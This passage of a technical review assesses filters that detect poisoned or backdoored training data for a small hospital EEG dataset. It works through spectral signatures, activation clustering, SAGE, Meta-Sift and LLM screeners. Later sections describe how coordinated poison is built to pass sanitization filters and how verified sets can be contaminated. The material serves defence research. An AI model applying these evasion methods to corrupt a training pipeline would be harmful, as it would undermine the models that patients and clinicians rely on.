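| Spectral signatures | Under half the class, with a known upper limit | Far from the honest average, compared with the widest honest variation |
| SPECTRE | A roughly known share | Far from the honest average, compared with honest variation in the same direction |
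| Deep k-NN | Fewer than half of k | Among records with a different label |

### Three poisoned recordings in a class of 60

Suppose a class has 60 recordings, of which three are poisoned and ten others come from one honest patient. A group that makes up a share q of the class and lies a distance d from the rest adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance in that direction. Splitting the group off lowers the k-means total by 60 times that amount. Activation clustering and spectral signatures therefore tend to pick out the same group, and at the same distance they are more likely to pick out the patient's ten recordings than the three poisoned ones.

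| Group | Share of the class | q(1 − q) | How many times further away the three poisoned recordings must be to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three poisoned recordings | 5% | 0.048 | – |
| Ten recordings from one patient | 17% | 0.139 | 1.7 |
| Twenty recordings from one device | 33% | 0.222 | 2.2 |

If the poisoned recordings and the patient's recordings both lie ten standard deviations from the rest, in different directions, the poison adds 4.75 to a variance of 1 and the patient's recordings add 13.9. The top singular direction therefore points towards the patient's recordings. A team that expects three poisoned recordings would remove four or five of the patient's clean recordings and none of the poisoned ones. K-means would put the patient's ten recordings in the smaller cluster and leave the poison in the larger one. A size limit of 35% would flag the patient, or the device in the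 last row. A limit of 10% would flag neither, but the class would pass as clean with the poison still in it.

Without such a subgroup, both methods can recover the three recordings if they are far enough from the rest. Splitting a single bell-shaped cloud of 60 recordings down the middle lowers the k-means total by about 38 squared standard deviations, so k-means will separate the poisoned recordings instead only if they are at least 3.7 standard deviations away. The true threshold is higher because, with only 60 recordings, some directions are wider than others by chance. The proof for spectral signatures requires a distance of 11 standard deviations when 5% of the class is poisoned. A version of the proof for limited samples also requires about 650 records for five activations and 26,000 for 128, ignoring constant factors.

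Retraining without the suspicious cluster would sometimes keep the honest patient's recordings from being mistaken for poison. Suppose the retrained model is right 65% of the time. If its errors on the ten recordings were independent, it would mislabel most of them, and so wrongly flag the patient, about 9% of the time. If it always got all ten right or all ten wrong, as it might with such similar recordings, it would wrongly flag the patient 35% of the time. The check also works only for poison with false labels. The retrained model may well give clean-label poison the label it already has, and the check would then miss it.

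SPECTRE could find the poison in this example if the team knew the covariance of the honest recordings. Whitening would shrink the variance along the patient's direction to 1 and leave the variance along the poison's at 5.75. But the team has to estimate the covariance from the same 60 recordings, and a robust estimate may discard some of the patient's as contamination, which would make the patient's other recordings stand out again. The theory, the same as for the variance filter, requires about 10,000 records for five dimensions with 5% poisoned. Hayase and colleagues had only 5,000 images per class and often needed more than five dimensions, so the theory clearly overstates how many records are needed. But one of their weaker attacks took at least 85 dimensions to detect, and 60 recordings can span only 59.

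In Deep k-NN, seven neighbours (k = 7) would be enough to outvote three poisoned recordings, provided the neighbours come from different patients. Peri and colleagues recommend a much larger k, between one and two times the size of the largest class. That advice is based on tests with ten classes and fails with two. If each class has 60 recordings, the largest possible k is 119. At that setting, every recording has 59 neighbours with its own label and 60 with the other, so the filter would delete the whole dataset.

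### Which network to use

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE need a network that has learned the trigger. Deep k-NN works better with a network that hasn't learned it, because training on poisoned labels distorts the distances between records. Dey and Islam found this with their neighbour filter.

A network trained from scratch on 200 recordings can memorise all of them. It may fit three poisoned recordings as separate exceptions without learning the pulse they share, and a filter would then have no common direction to find. The network may also learn to recognise individual patients, since that is an easy way to remember labels if most of a patient's recordings have the same one.

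Both original studies tested mixed classes, and the filters still separated the poison almost perfectly. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets". Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest that a network doesn't learn to separate 7s from 8s sharply if it never has to tell them apart. That makes sense with thousands of images per class, but less so for a network that has memorised 20 patients.

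Cross-validation helps find wrong labels, but it can cause these filters to miss poisoned records. If all three poisoned recordings come from one patient, a network trained without that patient was never trained on the trigger, and its activations may not respond to it.

A network pretrained on other people's EEG hasn't memorised the hospital's recordings, but it hasn't learned the trigger either, and it may discard the detail that would reveal the trigger. For example, training a network to recognise sleep stages does little to make it preserve a brief pulse at one electrode. Pretrained networks are better suited to detecting feature collision, because the attacker has deliberately altered those records to shift their activations in a similar network.

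A compromise is to start with a pretrained network and train only its last few layers on the hospital's recordings. The network can then memorise less, but the later layers can't recover what the earlier ones have discarded. If the team plants its own trigger in the training recordings and the trigger doesn't change predictions for held-out patients, the network hasn't learned it as a general rule, and a clean result from the filter is very weak evidence that the recordings aren't poisoned.

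### The original results and later tests

The first results were excellent, but they came from tests on attacks that were easy to detect. Activation clustering identified every poisoned image in a set of traffic signs and every poisoned text in a set of film reviews. On the traffic signs, however, the attack failed unless more than 10% of the target class was poisoned. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 in CIFAR-10. In the worst case they list, 57 of 250 remained after filtering, but retraining still cut attack success from 74% to 2%.

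Peri and colleagues ran the test that most resembles screening a small medical dataset, with 500 images in ten classes and five poisoned images per trial. Over 102 trials, Deep k-NN removed all 510 poisoned images and wrongly removed 4.3% of the clean ones, or about 21 per trial. Their network had already trained on 48,000 clean images from the same collection, an advantage that few EEG teams have.

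They also found that the filter did worse when the attacker's target class had less than 70% as many records as the others. Copying that class's records until the classes were equal in size solved the problem. In their test, the poison carried the label of a larger class. If it carried the rare label instead, copying would multiply the poison too, and each copy's label would count in favor of keeping the others.

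Hayase and colleagues showed that the two older filters fail quickly as the number of poisoned images falls. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger.

| Poisoned images added to 5,000 | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |

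With 125 poisoned images, both older filters made the attack more successful, because they mostly removed clean images. SPECTRE did much better, but all three filters were given the expected number of poisoned images.

Other attacks also defeated the older filters. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), which used physical objects such as sunglasses as triggers, activation clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean images and missed 35% to 76% of poisoned ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that contained 100 poisoned ones, and in most tests none of the 135 was poisoned. That attack leaves little separation between poisoned and clean images, and later attackers have removed this separation on purpose.

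Silhouette scores can also be misleading. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that many clean sets of images scored higher than sets containing backdoor samples.

#### The 2025 review

In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers had tested backdoor defences in 183 papers. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knew about the defence. Most didn't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack, which is probably the usual situation for a hospital.

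They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. Of the four methods here, they tested only spectral signatures, with its default settings. The table gives averages over several attacks and networks on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes. The last column is a calculation that assumes the attacker gives every poisoned image the same false label.

| Share of all data poisoned | Attack success after filtering | Accuracy on clean images | Share of the target class poisoned |
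|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41% | 54% | 33% |
| 1% | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% | 55% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 47% | 95% |

Accuracy after filtering was 69% when the data contained no poison. Abad and colleagues conclude that the filter often preserves accuracy without stopping the attack.

Part of the failure follows from the scoring formula. When half a class is poisoned, the poisoned and clean averages are equally far from the overall average, so their squared projections are about the same. Beyond half, clean images score higher and the filter removes them first. Three poisoned recordings in a class of 60 wouldn't cause this problem, so the results at higher poisoning rates are a poor guide to how well the filter would work for a hospital. The first row is more worrying, because two-thirds of the class was still clean.

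### Tests on medical images and sensor data

Tamang (2026) ran one of the few medical tests, in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*. He used 4,708 chest X-rays, 1,214 of them in the target class, and added a bright square to the corner of some images from the other class before changing their labels. With 1% of the data poisoned, or about 47 images, activation clustering caught 99.6% of the poisoned images on average. It flagged no clean X-rays in any of five runs. The poisoned share of the class, nearly 4%, is similar to three recordings in 60, but Tamang's test had more than 1,200 clean images for comparison, and the trigger was plainly visible.

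The same filters failed on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, although the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Activation clustering flagged nothing, probably because half the target class was poisoned and the software ignored any cluster larger than 35% of its class. Spectral signatures had an AUROC of 0.545, close to guessing. The scoring formula predicts this second failure when half the class is poisoned, though Tamang calls it unexplained.

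On clean CIFAR-10 images, activation clustering raised no false alarms in three runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. The runs differed only in the random seed. A hospital could train several networks with different seeds and see which recordings are flagged every time, though a genuine recording from an unusual patient might be among them.

A December 2026 search of preprints found no test of these four filters on EEG or ECG. The closest evidence, from other kinds of sensor data, is mixed. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), poisoned and clean samples did not form separate clusters, although the attack succeeded 98% of the time. *TrojanTime* had better results with a simpler score, the strength of each sample's activations in the later layers. When 10% of the data was poisoned, isolating the 5% of samples with the highest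 scores was enough to start training the backdoor out of the model.

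## Filters that start from a few verified records

Most of the filters described so far estimate what is normal from data that may already contain poison. A verified set is a small group of records that someone has confirmed, by separate inspection, to be honest or poisoned. It gives a filter a reference that the attacker hasn't shifted.

A reference built from a few verified records is cleaner than one built from the whole dataset, but noisier because it is small. Suppose ten of the 100 recordings labelled "no seizure" are poisoned and lie d standard deviations from the honest average on some feature. They move the average of all 100 by d/10. The average of 20 verified honest recordings doesn't move, but it has more than twice the random error. If recordings were independent, the verified average would be more accurate only when d was above 2. Recordings from the same patient are not independent,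 so the 20 should come from as many patients as possible.

Most published filters of this kind need far more than 20 verified records. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that several well-known defences need 100 to 1,000 clean images. *SCR*, a filter from November 2026, still needs a small set of clean, correctly labelled images.

### Learning what clean records look like

Some filters train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the verified set. In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, makes artificial records and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. *De-Pois* (2021) uses the generator to enlarge the verified set, trains a second GAN on the enlarged set, and uses its discriminator to score the other records. The scores of the verified records determine the cut-off. The paper reports an average accuracy above 0.9 in its tests against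 four types of attack, but the method normally needs 20% of the training data as its verified set. According to Han and colleagues, accuracy falls to about 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%. For the hospital, 20% would be 40 recordings and 0.5% would be one. *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (2022) reports a way to evade the filter.

Smutny (2025) tested a simpler version on handwritten digits, with a separate discriminator for each digit. Each one learned from 1,000 clean images and scored new images by how well they matched its digit. The discriminator for 0 clearly separated zeros from other digits, but the one for 4 gave many 1s and 9s higher scores than real 4s, so it would have missed those images if they had been mislabelled as 4s.

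Smutny then altered the pixels of correctly labelled images. The discriminators caught every altered image once the changes reached 0.2 to 0.3, presumably on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They were not sensitive enough to catch changes below 0.1. The cut-off was the average score of clean images, so it would flag about half of all clean images if scores spread evenly around the average. In the EEG set, that would be about 97 of 194 clean recordings. The hospital also has only 100 recordings per label in total, a tenth of what each discriminator needed for training.

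### What a few poisoned records do to a verified set

All these methods depend on the verified records being clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, put poisoned images into the verified sets of five defences. The five were a frequency detector, which looks for patterns that natural images rarely contain; MNTD, which judges whether a whole model has a backdoor; I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, which try to remove a backdoor from a trained model; and MW-Net, which gives less weight to records with wrong labels.

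| Defence | Poisoned images in the verified set | Measure | With a clean set | With the poisoned set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3% | 50% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 13% | 82% | 97% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 19% | 63% | 97% |
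| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91% | 82% | 70% |

Zeng and colleagues say that these defences deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the verified set is poisoned. Their figures support this only for I-BAU. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, they tested Neural Cleanse at 3%, and MW-Net still helped at 20%. The difference offers a hospital little reassurance, since one poisoned recording in a verified set of 20 is already 5%.

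*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a less fragile method, which looks for backdoor triggers in a trained model's inputs. The detector's AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of its trusted set contained the trigger it was trying to detect, though one variant's AUROC fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Performance barely changed when 1% of the trusted set contained a different trigger, which suggests that contamination is most harmful when it comes from the attack the filter is trying to find.

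### Whether people can verify records by looking

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people can pick out clean images. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and made 16 datasets, each with a different attack. Every dataset had 1,000 small photographs, 100 of them poisoned. Three inspectors checked each dataset. They saw every image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

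| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images the inspectors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8% |
| Labels and images | 10 | 11% |
| Images only | 5 | over 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9% of the clean images. If that rate held in the last row, about 9.5% of the images they approved would still be poisoned, compared with 10% before inspection.

The same weakness would affect the hospital's verified set. If six of the 200 recordings are poisoned and the team picks 20 at random, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 20 is poisoned. If a neurologist then rejects suspicious recordings as successfully as these inspectors did, the chance falls to 5% for flipped labels but only to 42% for faint changes to the signal.

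The inspectors weren't doctors, and the images were photographs of everyday things, so a neurologist might do better on EEG. But in a small test in *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists who sorted 50 ECGs into real recordings and model-generated ones were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The generated ECGs weren't poisoned, but the result suggests that a plausible waveform is weak evidence that nobody has altered the file. Comparing a file with the original on the recording machine is much stronger verification.

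### Choosing the clean records automatically

Software could choose the clean records instead. Zeng and colleagues first tried five existing outlier scores, keeping the least suspicious images of each class. Several of the scores did worse than random selection in some tests. In the worst case, only 10% of the attacked class was poisoned, but all 100 images that one method chose from it were poisoned.

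Their own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. The idea is that a model trained on clean records should fit poisoned ones badly. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on all the data for one pass.
2. Train it further while a small second network gives each record a weight based on its loss. Adjust the second network so that the records with low weights have the highest possible loss.
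3. Repeat this several times from different random starts. Use each result to weight randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images, and average the weights.
4. Keep the records with the highest average weights for each label.

In all 12 attacks tested on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift chose 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. It still chose only clean images when 40% of the attacked data was poisoned, but failed at 50%, where the method's assumption of a clean majority no longer holds. The chosen set also stayed clean in three attacks where attackers who knew the method added noise to make their poisoned images look clean to it. One of these results is weak evidence, because the noise also cut attack success from 100% to 10% or less. Another is more convincing, because the backdoor still worked about 90% of the time.

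Meta-Sift can be selective because it needs only a small part of a large dataset. Zeng and colleagues think it can reliably choose about 5% of the data, or ten of the hospital's 200 recordings. Those ten would probably be the most typical, so the verified set might contain no patient with a rare epilepsy. Training two networks is also much harder with 200 recordings than with 50,000 images, and flipping or rotating an EEG trace can change its medical meaning.

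### SAGE: a vote among honest and poisoned examples

Han and colleagues point out that careful inspection may turn up poisoned records as well as clean ones, and that most defences use only the clean ones. A filter that has only clean examples must treat every unusual record as suspicious. Confirmed poisoned examples show which kind of unusual record to look for, which could keep the filter from wrongly flagging patients with rare conditions.

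With only a few dozen examples, a classifier trained to separate honest from poisoned records would overfit. SAGE avoids fitting anything to the verified set:

1. Train a feature extractor on a separate dataset. In each training step, the extractor predicts the labels of some images from their similarity to others whose labels it has. This trains it to place images of the same class close together.
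2. Freeze the extractor, and use it to turn every record in the suspect dataset into a list of 256 numbers.
3. Compare each unverified record with every verified one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
4. Let each verified record vote, with more weight for more similar records. Remove the unverified record if the poisoned examples have at least half of the total weight.

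The score is

ĝ = Σ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ),

where sⱼ is the similarity to verified record j, and gⱼ is 1 if that record is poisoned and 0 if it is honest. The scale τ determines how strongly the most similar records dominate the vote. SAGE learns it in the first step and then keeps it fixed. Han and colleagues report values of about 13 and about 3.5 for what appears to be the same set-up, so the example below uses both.

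Suppose the hospital has verified one poisoned recording and two honest ones, A and B, and wants to score four others:

| Recording to score | Similarity to the poisoned example | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Score with τ = 13 | Score with τ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned in the same way | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 93% | 63% |
| Ordinary and honest | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2% | 23% |
| Poisoned in another way | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7% | 28% |
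| Honest, from a patient with a rare epilepsy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 74% | 45% |

For the first recording with τ = 13, the poisoned example's weight is exp(11.7), or about 120,600. A's weight is about 9,000 and B's is about 13, so the poisoned example has 93% of the total weight. The filter removes this recording and keeps the second. It misses the third because the verified poison came from a different attack.

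The last recording isn't much like any of the examples, but the vote depends only on which examples are closest. With τ = 13, SAGE would remove this honest recording because it is slightly closer to the poisoned example than to the honest ones. With τ = 3.5, SAGE would keep it. Verifying one honest recording from the same patient would probably lead SAGE to keep it with τ = 13 as well.

The scale τ also determines how easily a few poisoned examples can outweigh many honest ones. If there are two poisoned and 20 honest examples, and a record is equally similar to all examples within each group, its similarity to the poisoned group must be higher by more than ln(10)/τ for that group to outweigh the honest one. This margin is 0.18 when τ is 13 and 0.66 when τ is 3.5.

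#### Attacks without a trigger

In the main tests, the attacker altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, without changing their labels, to make a model misclassify one chosen target image. Han and colleagues used three attacks (feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching), each at three strengths, with 20 trials of each combination. Bullseye polytope surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space. Gradient matching alters images so that training on them changes the model's parameters as training on a wrongly labelled target would.

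The verified set had two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images, 22 in total. The extractor was trained on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in 100 other classes. EPIC, one of the filters used for comparison, drops images whose gradients are isolated from those of the other images.

| Filter | Images removed | Poisoned images removed, of 500 | Attack success |
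|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15–100% |
| SAGE | 769–995 | 480–500 | 0–5% |
| Deep k-NN | 205–406 | 19–219 | 0–20% |
| EPIC | 9,190–20,174 | 57–481 | 0–15% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 24–105 | 15–60% |

Between 35% and 51% of the images that SAGE removed were clean, but this was a small loss, at most about 1% of all the clean images. At the same rate, the hospital would lose one or two clean recordings. Deep k-NN did much worse than in the original tests by Peri and colleagues. Meta-Sift's test was partly unfair, because Han and colleagues removed the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, whereas its designers built it to choose a clean set from the top of the ranking.

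The differences in attack success are less certain than those in detection. No successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%. In one gradient-matching setting, Deep k-NN removed 205 images, only 19 of them poisoned, yet the model's accuracy fell from 95% to 90% and attack success from 75% to 10%. Removing 0.4% of the images should hardly affect accuracy, so the filtered and unfiltered models may have trained under different conditions. If so, part of the drop in attack success may not be due to the filters.

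#### Backdoors

Han and colleagues also tested four clean-label backdoors, each with 500 poisoned images, or 10% of one class. Narcissus uses a trigger designed to push images strongly towards the attacker's class. The three "Wicked" attacks add existing triggers to carefully chosen images. This comparison adds two rival filters, confusion training, which adds mislabelled clean images so that the model can fit little except the poison, and FLARE, which combines activations from every layer of the network. The table gives attack success after filtering, with the finished model's accuracy on clean images in the last row.

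| Attack | No filter | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 7% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 95% | 93–95% | 90–95% | 90–94% | 91–95% | 46–55% |

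FLARE stopped the backdoors best but discarded so much data that the models were of little use. SAGE offered the best compromise on the three Wicked attacks, but the triggers still worked 13% to 46% of the time, which would be unacceptable in a medical model.

#### A second dataset and a less balanced verified set

SAGE found fewer poisoned images in Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. Against the bullseye polytope attack, it removed 187 images, including 126 of the 250 poisoned ones (50% recall). Attack success still fell from 30% to 10%, possibly because the attack needs most of its poisoned images to work. Deep k-NN lowered it to 20%, and EPIC left it at 30%.

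The mix of honest examples mattered more than their number. With honest examples from every class, two poisoned ones were enough to find most of the poison in CIFAR-10. When Han and colleagues chose the honest examples at random, they needed about five poisoned ones for similar recall, and SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 honest images. They report 180 to 220 removed with balanced examples, although their main results imply 272 to 505. Balance made a large difference either way, because in the vote an honest image from a class with no honest example may be closest to a poisoned one.

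The hospital would probably have to balance patients as well as its two labels. If the one poisoned example comes from one of the patients, that patient's nine honest recordings may resemble it more than they resemble other patients' recordings. One verified honest recording from each of the 20 patients would reduce this risk.

#### Starting from 200 recordings

Before using SAGE, a hospital would have to find some poisoned recordings itself. If six of 200 recordings are poisoned and a perfect inspector checks them in random order, finding two means checking 57 recordings on average, and leaves only four poisoned ones for SAGE to find. People who looked for faint changes to photographs recognised just 14% of the altered ones. An inspector with that detection rate would have only a 20% chance of finding two or more of the poisoned recordings, even after checking all 200. SAGE is therefore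 better suited to an investigation that has already confirmed some tampering than to routine screening.

The extractor is the other obstacle. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, and its 100 classes keep the extractor from specialising in a few categories. An EEG team would need a large archive recorded with similar equipment, but it might have only a few diagnostic labels. Like other pretrained networks, the extractor could also miss a faint alteration. Han and colleagues warn that performance may decline on medical images and that non-image signals would need separate tests.

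They discuss adaptive attacks but did not test any. They argue that an attacker wouldn't have the extractor or know which records the defender will verify. The first point is weak if the extractor was trained on a public dataset, since an attacker could train a similar one. They also acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned records differ from each other, so that finding two would reveal little about the rest.

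The SAGE paper also does not test what happens if someone verifies a poisoned record as honest. In the EEG example with τ = 13, adding a mistakenly verified recording with a similarity of 0.9 would lower the first recording's score from 93% to 48%, so SAGE would keep that poisoned recording.

### Language models as screeners

A language model might need even fewer examples, because it already has general knowledge of what sensor data should look like. Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini on motion data from phones and watches. The data came from three public datasets, each covering six activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. They gave short stretches of readings false labels, swapping some between similar activities, such as sitting and standing, and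 others between very different ones.

The prompt told the model to act as an expert and reason step by step. The model had to compare the readings with the pattern expected for each activity, decide whether the label was false, and suggest the correct label. Some prompts also included one or three correctly labelled examples of each activity, which serve as a small verified set. The ranges below cover the three datasets.

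| Examples of each activity | Model | False labels detected | Correct label suggested, when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3.5 | 83–97% | 13–28% |
| None | Gemini | 90–97% | 16–32% |
| None | GPT-4 | 97–100% | 83–97% |
| One | GPT-3.5 | 97–100% | 93–100% |
| One | Gemini and GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |
| Three | All three | 100% | 100% |

The detection rates are of very little use, because every label in the test was false. A program that always answered "poisoned" would score 100%, and the study has no false-alarm rate. Without examples, GPT-3.5 rejected 97% of the labels on one dataset but suggested the right activity only 13% of the time, less than the 20% expected from guessing among the other five activities. It was apparently rejecting labels without recognising the activity.

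The corrections are better evidence, since a model can't get them right by always giving the same answer, but they are still uncertain. The detailed results list only 30 label flips per dataset, and 30 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of 88%. With one example per activity, the detailed results also include a few wrong corrections that the summary counts as correct. Mithsara and colleagues don't report whether the examples came from different people than the test data, and readings from the same person would make the task easier.

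A conventional nearest-neighbour model matched GPT-4's perfect corrections on two of the datasets but reached only 63% on the third. The nearest-neighbour model needed 40,915 labelled readings per activity, so GPT-4's advantage is that it needs far fewer examples. Newer language models may also read signals better than the ones tested. But walking and sitting differ much more obviously than two EEG recordings with different labels, and the study didn't test changes to the signal itself.

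Using an outside company's model would also mean sending it patient data, which Mithsara and colleagues consider a serious drawback. A model running on the hospital's own computers would avoid this. GPT-4 took 12 to 25 seconds per answer, so at a similar speed the hospital could check 200 short recordings in less than an hour and a half. It could measure the missing false-alarm rate by including recordings it has already verified.

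## Poisoned data designed to pass the filter

Most tests so far have used poison that was not designed to get past the filter. An attacker who knows the filter can keep every poisoned record below the cut-off. The share of poison caught is then a poor measure of the filter, and the important measure is how much harm the remaining poison can do.

### Limits on the damage

A filter that removes every record outside a certain region also restricts what an attacker can use. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated the most damage that any poison inside that region could do to a linear classifier. They combined two filters, the distance to the class centre and the distance along the line between the centres. Their upper limit is

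M = max_P min_θ (1/n) L(θ; C ∪ P),

where C is the set of n clean records, P is any permitted number of poisoned records that pass the filter, θ is the model's parameters and L is the total loss. The attacker looks for poison that leaves even the best-fitting model with a high loss. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean records can't exceed the loss on all the records together, and M limits both.

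A limit of this kind, called a certificate, covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It assumes that the dataset is large enough for training loss to predict the loss on new cases, and that removing unpoisoned outliers barely changes the model. Neither assumption is safe with 20 patients, one of whom may be an outlier because of a rare epilepsy.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres, which poison can't move. They then made it estimate the centres from the poisoned data, as a real filter must. The table shows the results on two image datasets when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data.

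| Dataset | Error without poison | True centres, highest error in tests | True centres, certified limit | Estimated centres, error reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1% | 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish ("Dogfish") | 1% | 4% | 10% | 22% |

When the filter estimated the centres, the poison shifted them and so rotated the line between them, and the filter accepted records it would have rejected with the true centres. This attack takes a lot of poison, and both datasets were still resistant with 5% poison or less.

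Film reviews were much easier to attack. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 reviews, each represented by 89,527 word counts. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant features, which give an attacker many ways to change a record without crossing the cut-off.

The same effect would appear in the EEG data. If the features are independent and normally distributed, a cut-off that keeps 95% of genuine recordings lies 3.3 standard deviations from the centre with five features and 10.9 with 95 features. An invented record could then lie almost 10.9 standard deviations out in one direction and still pass, if it were otherwise average. Spread evenly over the 95 features, that distance is only 1.1 standard deviations in each, so checking the features separately wouldn't reveal the record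 either. Using fewer features limits how far a poisoned record can lie from the centre and still pass, provided the team chooses them before looking at the suspect data.

The hospital can't calculate a certificate for its own dataset, because that requires clean records. Steinhardt and colleagues intended certificates for comparing filters on known datasets at the design stage. The certificates also don't cover neural networks, where an attacker might steer training towards a bad solution.

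### Five filters against coordinated poison

A follow-up paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; final version in *Machine Learning*, 2022), tested five common filters against poisoned records designed to pass all of them. Each filter relies on an assumption that holds for accidental errors but not for records that one person has coordinated.

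| Filter | Assumption about poisoned records | Why coordinated poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | Each one is isolated | They are one another's neighbours |
| Residual outside the main directions | They don't affect the main directions | A tight group pulls a main direction towards itself |
| Loss of a provisional model | The model fits them badly | Fitting one fits the whole group, so the model has more to gain from fitting them |
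| Distance to the class centre | They must lie far out to do harm | Many records just inside the cut-off do harm together |
| Distance along the line between centres | They must lie far out along that line | The same |

In tests by Koh and colleagues, the attacker added poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, more records than the attacker had added, and the team trained a support vector machine on the rest. They judged each attack by its result against whichever filter countered it best.

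| Dataset | Clean training records | Features | Poisoned records | Error before | Error after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 390 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 54 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 124 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 750 | 11.9% | 29% |

Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poison need not weaken an attack on a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression. Their proof allows fractions of a record and assumes that the region a filter accepts is fixed and, for each class, convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Under these conditions, any model that an attacker can produce with some number of poisoned records can also be produced with no more than that number at just two distinct points, one in each class. This works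 because the poison affects a linear model only through its combined pull on the parameters, and copies of one point per class can supply the same pull.

In practice, the region of data that the filter accepts shifts when the poison changes, usually in the attacker's favour. Deleting exact duplicates does not solve this, because near-copies work too. The hospital also could not treat every tight cluster as suspicious, because each patient's ten genuine recordings already form one.

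The filters did stop all the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried. The filter based on distance to the class centre was essential, because without it an attacker can place records far enough out to change the model almost at will. The filters based on loss and on the line between centres each reduced the error by a few points on some datasets. The neighbour and main-direction filters made no difference to these attacks.

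#### What the attacker knew

The attacker in these experiments had unusual advantages, including access to the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training method. When the defender used a different loss function or a less exact training method, the attacks still got past most filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. A hospital that keeps its training method private may therefore benefit somewhat from a loss filter, although that filter has its own problems with 200 recordings.

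The attacker could also invent records, which did much more damage than only flipping labels. The invented records had to pass the filters but didn't have to look plausible to a human reader, so a poisoned email could consist of word counts that match no possible sentence. Koh and colleagues assumed there was too much data for anyone to inspect, but a neurologist can look through 200 recordings.

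#### What the smallest dataset shows

Dogfish had the fewest records, but Enron, with more than twice as many, was far more vulnerable. The separation between classes seems to matter more than the dataset's size. EEG tasks on which a model is only 65% accurate are therefore probably vulnerable, because their classes overlap heavily.

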